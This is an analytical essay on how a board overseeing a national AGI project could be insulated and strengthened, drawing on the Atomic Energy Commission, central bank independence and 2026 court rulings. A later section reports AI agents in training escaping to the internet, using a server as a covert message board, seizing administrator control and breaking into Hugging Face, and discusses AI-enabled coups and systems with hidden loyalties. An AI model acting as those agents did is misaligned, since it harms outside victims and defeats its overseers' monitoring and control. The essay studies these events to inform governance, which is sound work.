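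People still disagree about whether the majority was right. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article published after the government declassified the advisers' report, judged the advisers' opposition basically correct. The design they examined did not work, and the US succeeded in 1952 only because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a better one. But the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955, so Strauss had good reason to doubt that American restraint would be enough. Smyth argued that a refusal is easier to reverse than an order to proceed at full speed, which is true regardless of what the Soviet Union would do.

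### The case against Oppenheimer

President Dwight Eisenhower made Strauss chairman in 1953. That November William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide on the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee but was still a consultant to the commission, with access to secrets. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off that access, and in December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most were about his past ties to Communists, and one was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

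A three-member panel chosen by the commission heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was secretly giving Strauss information about Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. Robb questioned Oppenheimer at length about his confidential advice from 1949 and used it as evidence against him. In an exchange reproduced in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer first denied that his opposition to the bomb had been permanent, then conceded that he had signed a statement that it should never be produced.

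The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, citing defects in his character and his associations. Two of the four were Truman's appointees, so Eisenhower had not simply packed the commission. Smyth, who dissented, found no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever disclosed a secret and thought the record showed that he was no danger to security.

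The majority's defenders have a serious point, because Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend who wanted information for the Soviet Union. The majority also wrote that it attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. This claim is hard to accept in full, because the commission had included those opinions in the charges, and its officials already knew about the 1943 lie when they cleared him in 1947.

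The commission could also have dropped Oppenheimer quietly, since his contract was due to expire the day after the vote. Rabi said at the hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Dean, who had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the bomb, testified that he had complete integrity.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the commission had violated its own rules and that the process was biased and unfair. A board of experts that depends on secret evidence has the same weakness, because whoever controls security clearances can remove an adviser, or perhaps a board member, for unwelcome advice without having to give that as the reason.

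### Promoting reactors and regulating them

According to the reference article *Atomic Energy Acts*, experts in 1946 didn't see nuclear technology as a threat to public safety, and Congress provided few procedural safeguards. In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build and own reactors under licence. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) traces the private nuclear industry to this change. The commission now had to help the industry grow and also protect the public from it.

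These duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that there was not yet enough evidence that it would be safe there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and withheld the advisers' report. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the report, and in 1957 Congress gave the safety advisers a permanent legal role and required the commission to publish their reports on licence applications. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, because the companies would need a separate licence to operate the reactor. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

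The commission had a similar conflict over bomb tests. In March 1954 it and the military tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The commission also published booklets telling people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site not to worry about fallout. In 1990 Congress apologised to the people affected and offered some of them compensation. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer. The range is wide partly because scientists had to reconstruct people's doses decades later.

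The commissioners believed in the weapons and reactors they were responsible for, and safety objections could delay both, so these failures could happen without bribery. While a company board may become captured because it depends on the chief executive, the commission depended on the success of its programme and controlled much of the evidence that could have embarrassed it.

By the early 1970s outsiders were finding evidence of the commission's failings. Small-scale experiments in Idaho had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers expressed doubts, which its leaders had played down. A federal appeals court had also ruled in 1971 that the commission was making "a mockery" of a new environmental law.

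Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons and research to another new agency. The change took effect in 1975, which Walker (1997) gives as the end of the old commission's responsibility for civilian nuclear safety. The conflict of interest between promoting and regulating nuclear power was a major reason for the change, but Congress also wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources after the 1973 oil crisis. A presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old enthusiasm for promotion still influenced the new regulator.

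### Civilian control and its limits

The commission's best achievement was to take the bomb from the army and keep it in civilian custody during the early Cold War. Truman refused to transfer the weapons to the military in 1948, but he began transferring some during the Korean War, and the armed forces held nearly all of them after Eisenhower took office. However, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, distinguishes custody from use, and the military still needed the president's authority to use the weapons. The legal framework has lasted longer. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* replaced the text of the 1946 law but kept the commission, its general manager and both advisory committees. It is still the main US law on nuclear energy, and five commissioners still license reactors.

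Civilian control didn't keep the American stockpile small, and it grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Secrecy made it hard for anyone outside the programme to question this growth. The 1946 Act automatically classified all data on making atomic weapons unless the commission decided that publishing them was safe, and it allowed the death penalty for some disclosures intended to harm the country. Secrecy also achieved less than its supporters hoped. Seaborg thought the Soviet test showed that secrecy was hampering American scientists more than Soviet ones.

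People who write about a national AGI project have drawn more on the Manhattan Project and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than on the Atomic Energy Commission. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for binding expert votes would correct the weakness of the General Advisory Committee, whose advice nobody had to follow. But the commissioners had legal authority and still gave the decision to the president, and binding votes would not by themselves correct that weakness. An AGI board that also measured its success by the models it produced could repeat the commission's conflict over safety.

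The comparison is weakest on physical control. The commission could own every gram of fissile material because making it required enormous plants, and staff could notice when a bottle of it was missing. A thief can copy a trained AI model and leave the original in place. A bomb also does nothing until someone uses it, whereas AI agents have already broken out of tests at private companies. The commissioners had months to argue about a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build, but an AGI board might have to decide about a model that was already running.

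## Could an AGI board be insulated as a central bank's board is?

The Atomic Energy Commission's members had staggered terms and legal protection from dismissal, but Truman still overruled a majority of them. Central bankers have similar protections, but elected leaders usually let their decisions stand, even unpopular ones.

### How the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank work

A central bank issues money and steers interest rates. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), has a board of seven governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. They vote on interest rates together with the heads of five regional banks, which are owned by commercial banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets rates for the countries that use the euro. The six members of its executive board share that decision with the heads of those countries' central banks.

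| Rule | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 14 years, staggered | Eight years for the executive board, not renewable |
| Dismissal | By the president, "for cause" | By the EU's Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or unfitness |
| Budget | Its own income, with no vote in Congress | Its own income, with no vote in the European Parliament |
| Goal | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Stable prices first |
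| Votes | Published by name | Not published by name |
| Hearings | The chair testifies to Congress twice a year | The president appears before the European Parliament four times a year |
| Who can change the rules | Congress | All EU governments together, for most of them |

The ECB's treaty forbids its decision-makers from taking instructions from governments, and forbids governments from trying to influence them. An international AGI project could copy this rule, which is stricter than the IMF's because it covers the people who vote as well as the staff. Keeping individual votes secret also makes it harder for a government to punish its own central banker. Latvia barred its central bank governor from office in 2018 during a bribery investigation, but the Court of Justice overturned the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence. A national government would have found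 it harder to ignore that court than to ignore one of its own agencies.

### How many seats one president fills

If every Fed governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, and a president would fill

7 × 4 ÷ 14 = 2

of the seven seats in four years. A president who served eight years would fill four, a majority, but the fourth would open only about a year before he left office.

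Few governors stay for 14 years. If they stay for *s* years on average, a president fills about 28/*s* seats in four years, or four seats if the average is seven years. Trump in his first term and Joe Biden each appointed four new governors. When a governor leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of the term, and then the seat opens again. Lisa Cook joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, so Biden could nominate her again a year later for a full term ending in 2038, as the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts.

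Governors can also limit a president's influence by staying on the board. Jerome Powell's term as Fed chair ended in 2026, but he has apparently decided to remain an ordinary governor so that Trump can't fill his seat, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

A new AGI board would not have this protection at first, because one president would appoint every member. Suppose Congress copied the Fed's seven seats and gave the first members terms of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14 years. If they all served their full terms, that president's appointees would hold a majority for eight years. The project might build AGI before then. Congress could restrict the president's choice of members, as it did for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

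### Why a government might tie its own hands

The usual argument for central bank independence comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which Robert Barro and David Gordon applied to inflation in 1983. A government promises low inflation so that people will expect it. Once workers and companies have agreed wages on that basis, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and creates jobs for a while, so the government is tempted to break its promise.

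In a simple version of the model, the government's loss is

*L* = ½*π*² − *b*(*π* − *πᵉ*),

where *π* is inflation, *πᵉ* is the inflation people expected, and *b* is how much the government values the jobs that a surprise creates. Whatever people expect, the government's loss is smallest when *π* = *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 4 and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, breaking it with inflation of 4 per cent gives the government a loss of 8 − 16 = −8, which is a gain. People can foresee this, so they expect 4 per cent from the start. The government then produces 4 per cent, creates no extra jobs and suffers a loss of 8. Keeping its promise at that point would raise the loss to 16, because inflation below what people expected would destroy jobs.

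Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that the government could lower inflation by appointing a central banker who cares less than it does about short-term gains in employment. If the banker's *b* is 1, people expect inflation of 1 per cent and get it. Even by the government's own priorities, its loss falls from 8 to 0.5. This works only if the government can't dismiss the banker when it wants surprise inflation.

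### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no clear link between independence and growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm the economy.

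In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and were based on 16 features, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. Higher scores went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often the governor changed than to legal independence. Causation could run both ways, because governments also replace governors when inflation rises too high.

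Later researchers doubted that independence caused low inflation even in rich countries. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that banks and other lenders dislike inflation and, where they are politically strong, obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) studied data from 1980 to 2005 and found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries.

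*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, offers an explanation for these mixed results. Making a central bank independent lowered inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on their leaders' power. Leaders under weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy. Independence therefore probably helps some countries, but the law needs support from courts, legislators or organised interests. An AGI board would need supporters too, and they are harder to identify because many powerful companies and officials might want faster progress.

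### Pressure from presidents

Richard Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burton Abrams's *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006) uses White House tapes to show that Nixon pressed Burns, the Fed's chair, to expand the money supply faster. Nixon's aides also leaked a damaging story about Burns's pay and floated a plan to enlarge the Fed's board. Burns's protection from dismissal did not help, because Nixon never tried to dismiss him. The Fed cut rates, Nixon won easily, and inflation passed 12 per cent in 1974. Higher oil prices and the end of price controls caused part of that rise, and Burns doubted that higher interest rates could stop inflation at an acceptable cost.

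A 2001 law gave Turkey's central bank independence, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan changed the rules on appointments by decree in 2018. He believed that high interest rates caused inflation, and he dismissed three of the bank's governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last of them, Naci Ağbal, had just raised the main rate to 19 per cent. His successor cut it to 14 per cent by the end of 2021, and official inflation reached about 85 per cent in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the rate to 45 per cent within eight months.

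Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower rates. On 20 August, a housing official he had appointed published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and tried to dismiss her five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Cook denies the accusation and has called it a "manufactured pretext" for removing her over interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

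The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Powell over the cost of renovating two Fed buildings. WDIY reported that the department dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of a successor, who needed the Senate's approval. A for-cause rule doesn't stop prosecutors from investigating board members, and prosecutors would have more laws to use if an AGI board handled secret evidence.

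### The two rulings of June 2026

For most of the past century, US law let Congress protect the members of many commissions from dismissal over policy. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). *A President Unbound* notes that in 1988 the Court voted 7 to 1 to uphold similar protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

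Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. The Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. It found that the FTC exercised this power by making binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing companies. The majority argued that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame for bad decisions, and that commissions free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead. The dissenters replied that Congress had protected such commissioners for generations and that dozens of agencies relied on the arrangement.

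The Court decided Cook's case the same day and let her stay in office, by five votes to four, while she fights her dismissal. It upheld the for-cause rule for the Fed because the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, had also been independent of the president. It also held that judges may review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor. They should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the president merely wants someone "more congenial". A governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Trump's social media post provided none of these.

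Cook's victory was limited. The Court didn't decide whether she had done anything wrong, and it rejected her argument that "cause" covers only a short list of faults. It also said that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure. But the Fed's protection may be safer than it looks from the 5–4 vote. Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that that protection was unconstitutional, while the other dissenters objected mainly to how the majority had handled the case.

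Thomas also rightly pointed out that the early banks did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, and that the Fed's designers took much of their inspiration from Germany's central bank. If the history is that weak, the majority may have been moved partly by fear of the economic consequences, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh mentioned openly. An AGI board's lawyers could argue that political control of AGI would be at least as dangerous. But the majority offered no general exception for dangerous subjects, and nothing like an AGI board existed in 1791.

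### What protection could a new commission have?

A federal commission that licensed AI developers or controlled a government AGI project would exercise executive power at least as clearly as the FTC does. Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) concludes that Congress can't protect the senior officers of any federal executive agency from dismissal without cause. A president could therefore probably dismiss members of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed expert board for refusing to approve a training run. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) lists nuclear energy among the fields whose regulators no earlier president had tried to take control of.

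The ruling did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of officials who only investigate and report, but a board limited to those tasks would lack the binding vote that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. Morgan Lewis thinks courts may also treat agencies with limited functions differently (*US Supreme Court reshapes independent agency removals, carves out Fed*, 2026). The ruling usually wouldn't cover the directors of a private company, because they don't exercise government power, but they also couldn't regulate other companies. Congress might try to place the AGI board inside the Fed, but the majority in Cook's case warned that it was not approving new powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

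Congress could also make dismissals less useful to a president. Suppose the law required four approvals from a board with five seats, counting empty seats as refusals. A president who dismissed two members for voting no would have only three left, and the board couldn't approve the run until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. This would give senators time to ask why the seats were empty. The rule would achieve little if the president's party controlled the Senate and wanted the run to go ahead, and a court might find that it interfered too much with the president's powers.

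In the FTC case, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have created some agencies at all if it had known that presidents could dismiss their leaders at will. A law creating an AGI board could address this in advance by ending the board's power to approve new training runs if a court strikes down the members' protection from dismissal. Nobody could then legally start a run until Congress passed a new law. This would give the president a strong reason not to dismiss members, but it could also halt the project when almost everyone wanted it to continue.

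### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Even if the Constitution allowed it, insulating an AGI board might not be wise. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may hand decisions to officials whom voters can't remove. The table applies several of his conditions to interest rates and to an AGI board, though the judgements about AGI are not his.

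| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | An AGI board |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a goal clearly enough to check | Yes, for example 2 per cent inflation | Only partly, because nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly |
| The public's preferences are fairly stable | Mostly, since people dislike high inflation | Doubtful, because people disagree about speed and risk |
| The government can't be trusted to keep its own promises | Yes, especially before elections | Yes, when a promised pause becomes costly |
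| The tools work, and outside experts can judge them | Fairly well | Much less, because safety methods are new and many experts might work for the project |
| The officials don't make major choices about values or the distribution of power | Mostly, though rates affect borrowers and savers differently | Not if they decide how people use AGI |
| Legislators can supervise the officials | Yes, through hearings and published decisions | Only a few of them, if the evidence is secret |

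An AGI board's success would be much harder to measure than a central bank's. Suppose Congress told the board to keep the chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 a year, but the true chance was ten times higher. The probability of ten years without a disaster would still be 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent if the board had met its target. Congress could therefore learn almost nothing from a disaster-free decade about whether the board was doing its job, whereas a central bank receives new inflation figures every month.

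Central bankers can also correct most of their mistakes. If the Fed raises rates too far, it can cut them at its next meeting, usually about six weeks later. People may lose jobs in the meantime, but the economy normally recovers. An AGI board could not recall a model once people had copied it, and a model that escaped control might prevent any correction.

Secrecy would weaken public criticism, the remaining check on the board. The Fed publishes its votes immediately, its minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after five years, and outside economists can test its reasoning against public data. An AGI board could publish its votes and general reasons for them, but publishing the evidence might help a rival or a thief. Without that evidence, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the board was being careful or had come to share the project's enthusiasm.

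Central banks have another advantage. The Fed carries out its own interest rate decisions, using its own money, and employs hundreds of economists who don't work for the president. Job security alone would not give an AGI board its own experts or control of the computers.

### The case for insulating a narrow power

Tucker's condition about broken promises gives the best reason to insulate an AGI board. A president might sincerely promise to stop training if a model failed a certain test. If it did fail, continuing could bring benefits before the next election, while any disaster might come later and harm mostly people who couldn't vote in it. A rival's progress would add to the pressure to continue. The president would then have good reasons to reinterpret the test, and the project's staff and foreign governments would foresee this when they heard the promise.

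The comparison with inflation isn't exact. In the monetary model, a government gains nothing in the end by breaking its promise of low inflation, because people learn to expect it. A government that ignored an AGI safety limit might gain from doing so, at other people's risk. But expectations could still matter between countries, because a rival may be more willing to slow down if it believes the other side's leaders can't simply cancel their own pause.

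This argument is much stronger for protecting a board's power to refuse a dangerous step than for protecting a general power to run the project. As Smyth argued about the hydrogen bomb, a refusal is easier to reverse than an approval. A board with only this veto would also avoid most choices about who benefits from AGI, especially if elected legislators set the risk limit it applies.

Delay can do permanent harm too, if people die waiting for a treatment or a less careful rival gets ahead. Elected leaders therefore need some way to overrule the board, and central banking offers a good model. Since 1967 Canada's finance minister has been able to give the Bank of Canada a written order about monetary policy, but must publish it. No minister has ever issued such an order. Britain's Treasury can take over interest rate decisions in extreme circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless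 Parliament approves it.

A similar rule for AGI would let the president override the board's refusal through a signed public order, which would expire unless Congress approved it within, say, two weeks. No run could start before Congress approved the order. The order could leave out technical details, but it would still reveal that the project had met a safety problem, which a rival might find useful. It would also prevent the president from presenting his decision as that of a board he had pressured in private. Limiting members to a single term, as the ECB does, would remove one source of that pressure because they could not be reappointed.

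## Would the board of a sole developer be stronger or weaker than a company board?

OpenAI's directors backed down in 2023 because most of their staff could have moved to Microsoft together. The staff of a single AGI project would have no comparable employer to join, so its board would have less reason to fear a walkout. But the board would also have no competing developer to compare its managers with, and a badly handled dismissal could stop the only AGI project.

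### Who could put pressure on the project

| Group | With several competing developers | With a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Can join a competitor, even as a group | Can resign or refuse to work, but have no similar employer |
| Funders | Can back a competitor | Investors can sell their shares; a legislature can cut a public project's budget |
| Suppliers | Can sell chips and computing power to others | Would risk their main customer |
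| Customers | Can switch | Can use older models or go without |
| The state | Can compare developers and regulate them from outside | Works closely with the project or runs it |

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government project might draft many or even most of the AI companies' employees. A dismissed leader couldn't then offer them jobs elsewhere. They could still strike, and the project would struggle to replace them. But strikers would lose their pay and eventually have to return to the same employer, so probably fewer would strike than signed the letter at OpenAI. The board might also learn less about problems, because an engineer who thought the leader reckless would have nowhere else to work and might keep quiet.

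Outsiders would also have less influence through money and equipment. Bostrom expects that a company with official backing might raise capital cheaply, which would make it less dependent on any one investor. A chipmaker that sold mainly to the project could hardly offer to equip a breakaway group, as Microsoft did in 2023. Foreign governments might have more leverage. Forethought suggests that they could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless the leading country shared its model. But they would be bargaining for access, and would have little reason to side with the board in a dispute with its chief executive.

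Competitors also examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible. Forethought worries that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct.

The state's position is harder to predict. Forethought points out that a government has limited attention and only one president. It would therefore probably work more closely with one project than with several, which would make the government and the project less independent of each other. The president could be the best ally of either the board or the chief executive in a dispute between them. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, so that foreigners feel safe investing. That promise would also remove a threat that might have made a chief executive obey the board, although the government could still forbid products.

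Without a competitor, directors would find it harder to judge managers. Suppose a model's safety tests are six months late. If every developer has similar delays, the tests are probably difficult, but if only one does, its managers are probably at fault. Directors of a single project couldn't make this comparison. They could ask two internal teams to test the same model without sharing results, but the same chief executive would control both teams' budgets and promotions.

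### When would a board dismiss the leader?

A simple model shows why a weaker threat from staff might not make the board bolder. Let *p* be the probability that a dismissal seriously disrupts the project, *L* the loss if it does, and *H* the expected harm from keeping the leader. Leaving other considerations aside, the board should dismiss him if

*pL* < *H*.

All the numbers that follow are invented. At a company with competitors, let *p* be 0.5, because the staff may leave, and let *L* be 100. The expected damage from dismissal is then

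0.5 × 100 = 50.

If the expected harm from keeping the leader is 60, the board should dismiss him. In a single project, *p* might fall to 0.1 because the staff have nowhere to go. But suppose a disrupted project would stand still for 50 weeks at a cost of 20 a week, which makes *L* 1,000. The expected damage is now

0.1 × 1,000 = 100,

and the board should keep him. Disruption is only a fifth as likely as before, but it would cost ten times as much.

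The harm from keeping a bad leader, *H*, would probably also be greater in a single project, since no competitor would limit what he could do. If *H* rose from 60 to 600, dismissal would again be the right choice. But directors can easily picture a stalled project, while *H* may depend on a small chance of an enormous loss, which is harder to picture. If a disaster would cause a loss of 20,000 and this leader adds one percentage point to its probability, *H* is 200 and the board should dismiss him. Much of the directors' evidence about that added probability would come from him, and if he persuaded them that it was only 0.3 points, they would put *H* at 60 and keep him.

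Directors might also disagree about whether a stoppage would be a loss. If OpenAI had collapsed in 2023, its work would mainly have moved to Microsoft, but the collapse of a single project would halt the work, at least in that country. A director who thought the project was moving too fast might welcome a halt, while one who feared a foreign rival would put *L* very high.

A leader who understands this calculation can try to raise *L*. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989) describes how managers protect their jobs by making investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. An AGI project's leader could do much the same by not appointing a capable deputy, or by handling the most important government relationships himself.

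### How late leaders learned of the 2026 incident

Boards often meet quarterly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, such a board meets slightly more than once per doubling. Between two meetings, the length grows by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7.

If the developer's best model could do ten-hour tasks at one board meeting, its best model could do 17-hour tasks by the next meeting and 80-hour tasks a year after the first. If the board dismissed the chief executive and took six months to find another, the interim leader would by then be running models that could do tasks nearly three times as long as those at the time of the dismissal.

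The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened much faster than that. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission, through a server that supplied software packages | An internal team saw some of this activity |
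| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents used the server as a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered |
| 11–13 July | After the tests resumed, agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack |
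| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and said so publicly on 21 July |

OpenAI's leaders could not have told their board about the link before 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and more than three weeks after on-call staff had discovered the message board. They also found the link partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face, an independent victim, was running its own investigation, and its evidence matched OpenAI's. If a single project's agents damaged only the project's own systems, nobody outside might notice.

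A board that met on 30 June and 30 September could have reviewed the company's conduct, but it would have had no chance to prevent the attack. At the first meeting, managers could have reported in good faith that staff had looked into an alert and seen no need to stop the test. By the second, the attack was over and OpenAI had shut down the model responsible.

Even the review afterwards depended on management. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also states that OpenAI set this scope. The period was a sensible choice for studying how about 1,200 agents cooperated, but it left out most of the warnings in May and June, which would matter more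 to directors who wanted to know why nobody had stopped the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

OpenAI has since set much shorter deadlines. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wants systems that can eventually shut down severe cases automatically. A board couldn't make decisions that quickly, but it could decide in advance what triggers a pause, who may order one and, above all, who may restart the work. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed clearer rules on all of these.

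### When AI does the work

Leaders normally need many people to carry out their plans, and any of those people can refuse or warn someone. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work, a leader might need only a few loyal people. The systems could be built to obey the leader personally, or could have secret loyalties that ordinary testing misses.

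The effect on warnings can be large. Suppose a leader has an illegal plan, and each person who must help has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If the plan needs *n* helpers, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^*n*.

| People needed | Chance that at least one reports the plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99 per cent |
| 10 | 40 per cent |
| 3 | 14 per cent |

The real figures could be worse, because a leader who needs only three helpers can choose the three he trusts most. They could be better if people on a small team find it harder to ignore what they are doing than people on a large team, who each see only a fragment of the work.

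With AI labour, human staff could also no longer paralyse the project by walking out after a dismissal, so *p* would fall further. That helps the board if the AI systems accept instructions from whoever legally runs the project. If they obey the dismissed leader instead, he could keep the project running without the board. So besides locking him out of his office, as a company's directors can, an AGI project's directors would need to know who held the passwords and what the models had been trained to obey.

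Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer outside experts could examine its systems. It also argues that a single project's internal checks would be less secure than the pressure of competition. The project could drop an inconvenient rule just by changing its policy, without the risk of failure that a company takes when it ignores its customers. Forethought has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

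AI systems could themselves act as a check on a sole developer. One suggestion, from a Future of Life Institute podcast with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is to build systems that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several people with power. The board could be one of the recipients. Such a system might report more reliably than an employee who fears for his job.

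The Hugging Face attack gives mixed evidence about this. One agent's recorded reasoning shows it hesitating to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers, then going ahead after another agent posted the message "GO". Some other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But the agents did not dependably follow the company's rules, and OpenAI found their activity through its own monitoring, after the break-in. Better training might help, but whoever controlled the training could also decide whom the systems reported to.

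Forethought also offers objections to its own view. A single project might be much easier to protect from theft, or someone might design effective checks. People who think AI is likely to escape human control may also accept more concentrated power in exchange for slower development. Forethought puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other estimates, and someone with a higher estimate could reasonably weigh the risks differently.

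Safeguards can also be abused. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders might use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. This is a serious problem for any board the president appoints, because the people claiming to prevent a seizure of power would also be gaining control of the project.

### What could strengthen the board?

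**A named successor** would mainly reduce *L*. In the earlier example, the prospect of a 50-week stoppage made dismissing the leader worse than keeping him. If a prepared successor could restart the project in ten weeks, the loss would fall to 200 and the expected damage to 20, so the board should dismiss a leader whose expected harm was 60. The successor would need access to the computers and a working relationship with the government before any crisis began. The board should also have to approve any dismissal or demotion of the successor, since the leader would have an obvious reason to attempt it. But a deputy who works beside the leader every day may come to share his views, and a successor who has agreed to serve can still back out, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI.

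A board can't judge whether dismissal is necessary if all its evidence comes from the person it might dismiss. **Independent staff and lawyers** could commission an inquiry that covered May and June as well as the week management had chosen. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for Afghan reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand records and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Her separate risk team would keep the people who decide whether to accept a risk from also measuring it. Staff would be difficult to find because few people know both AI and auditing. Directors might also be too timid to follow the staff's advice, even if it was excellent.

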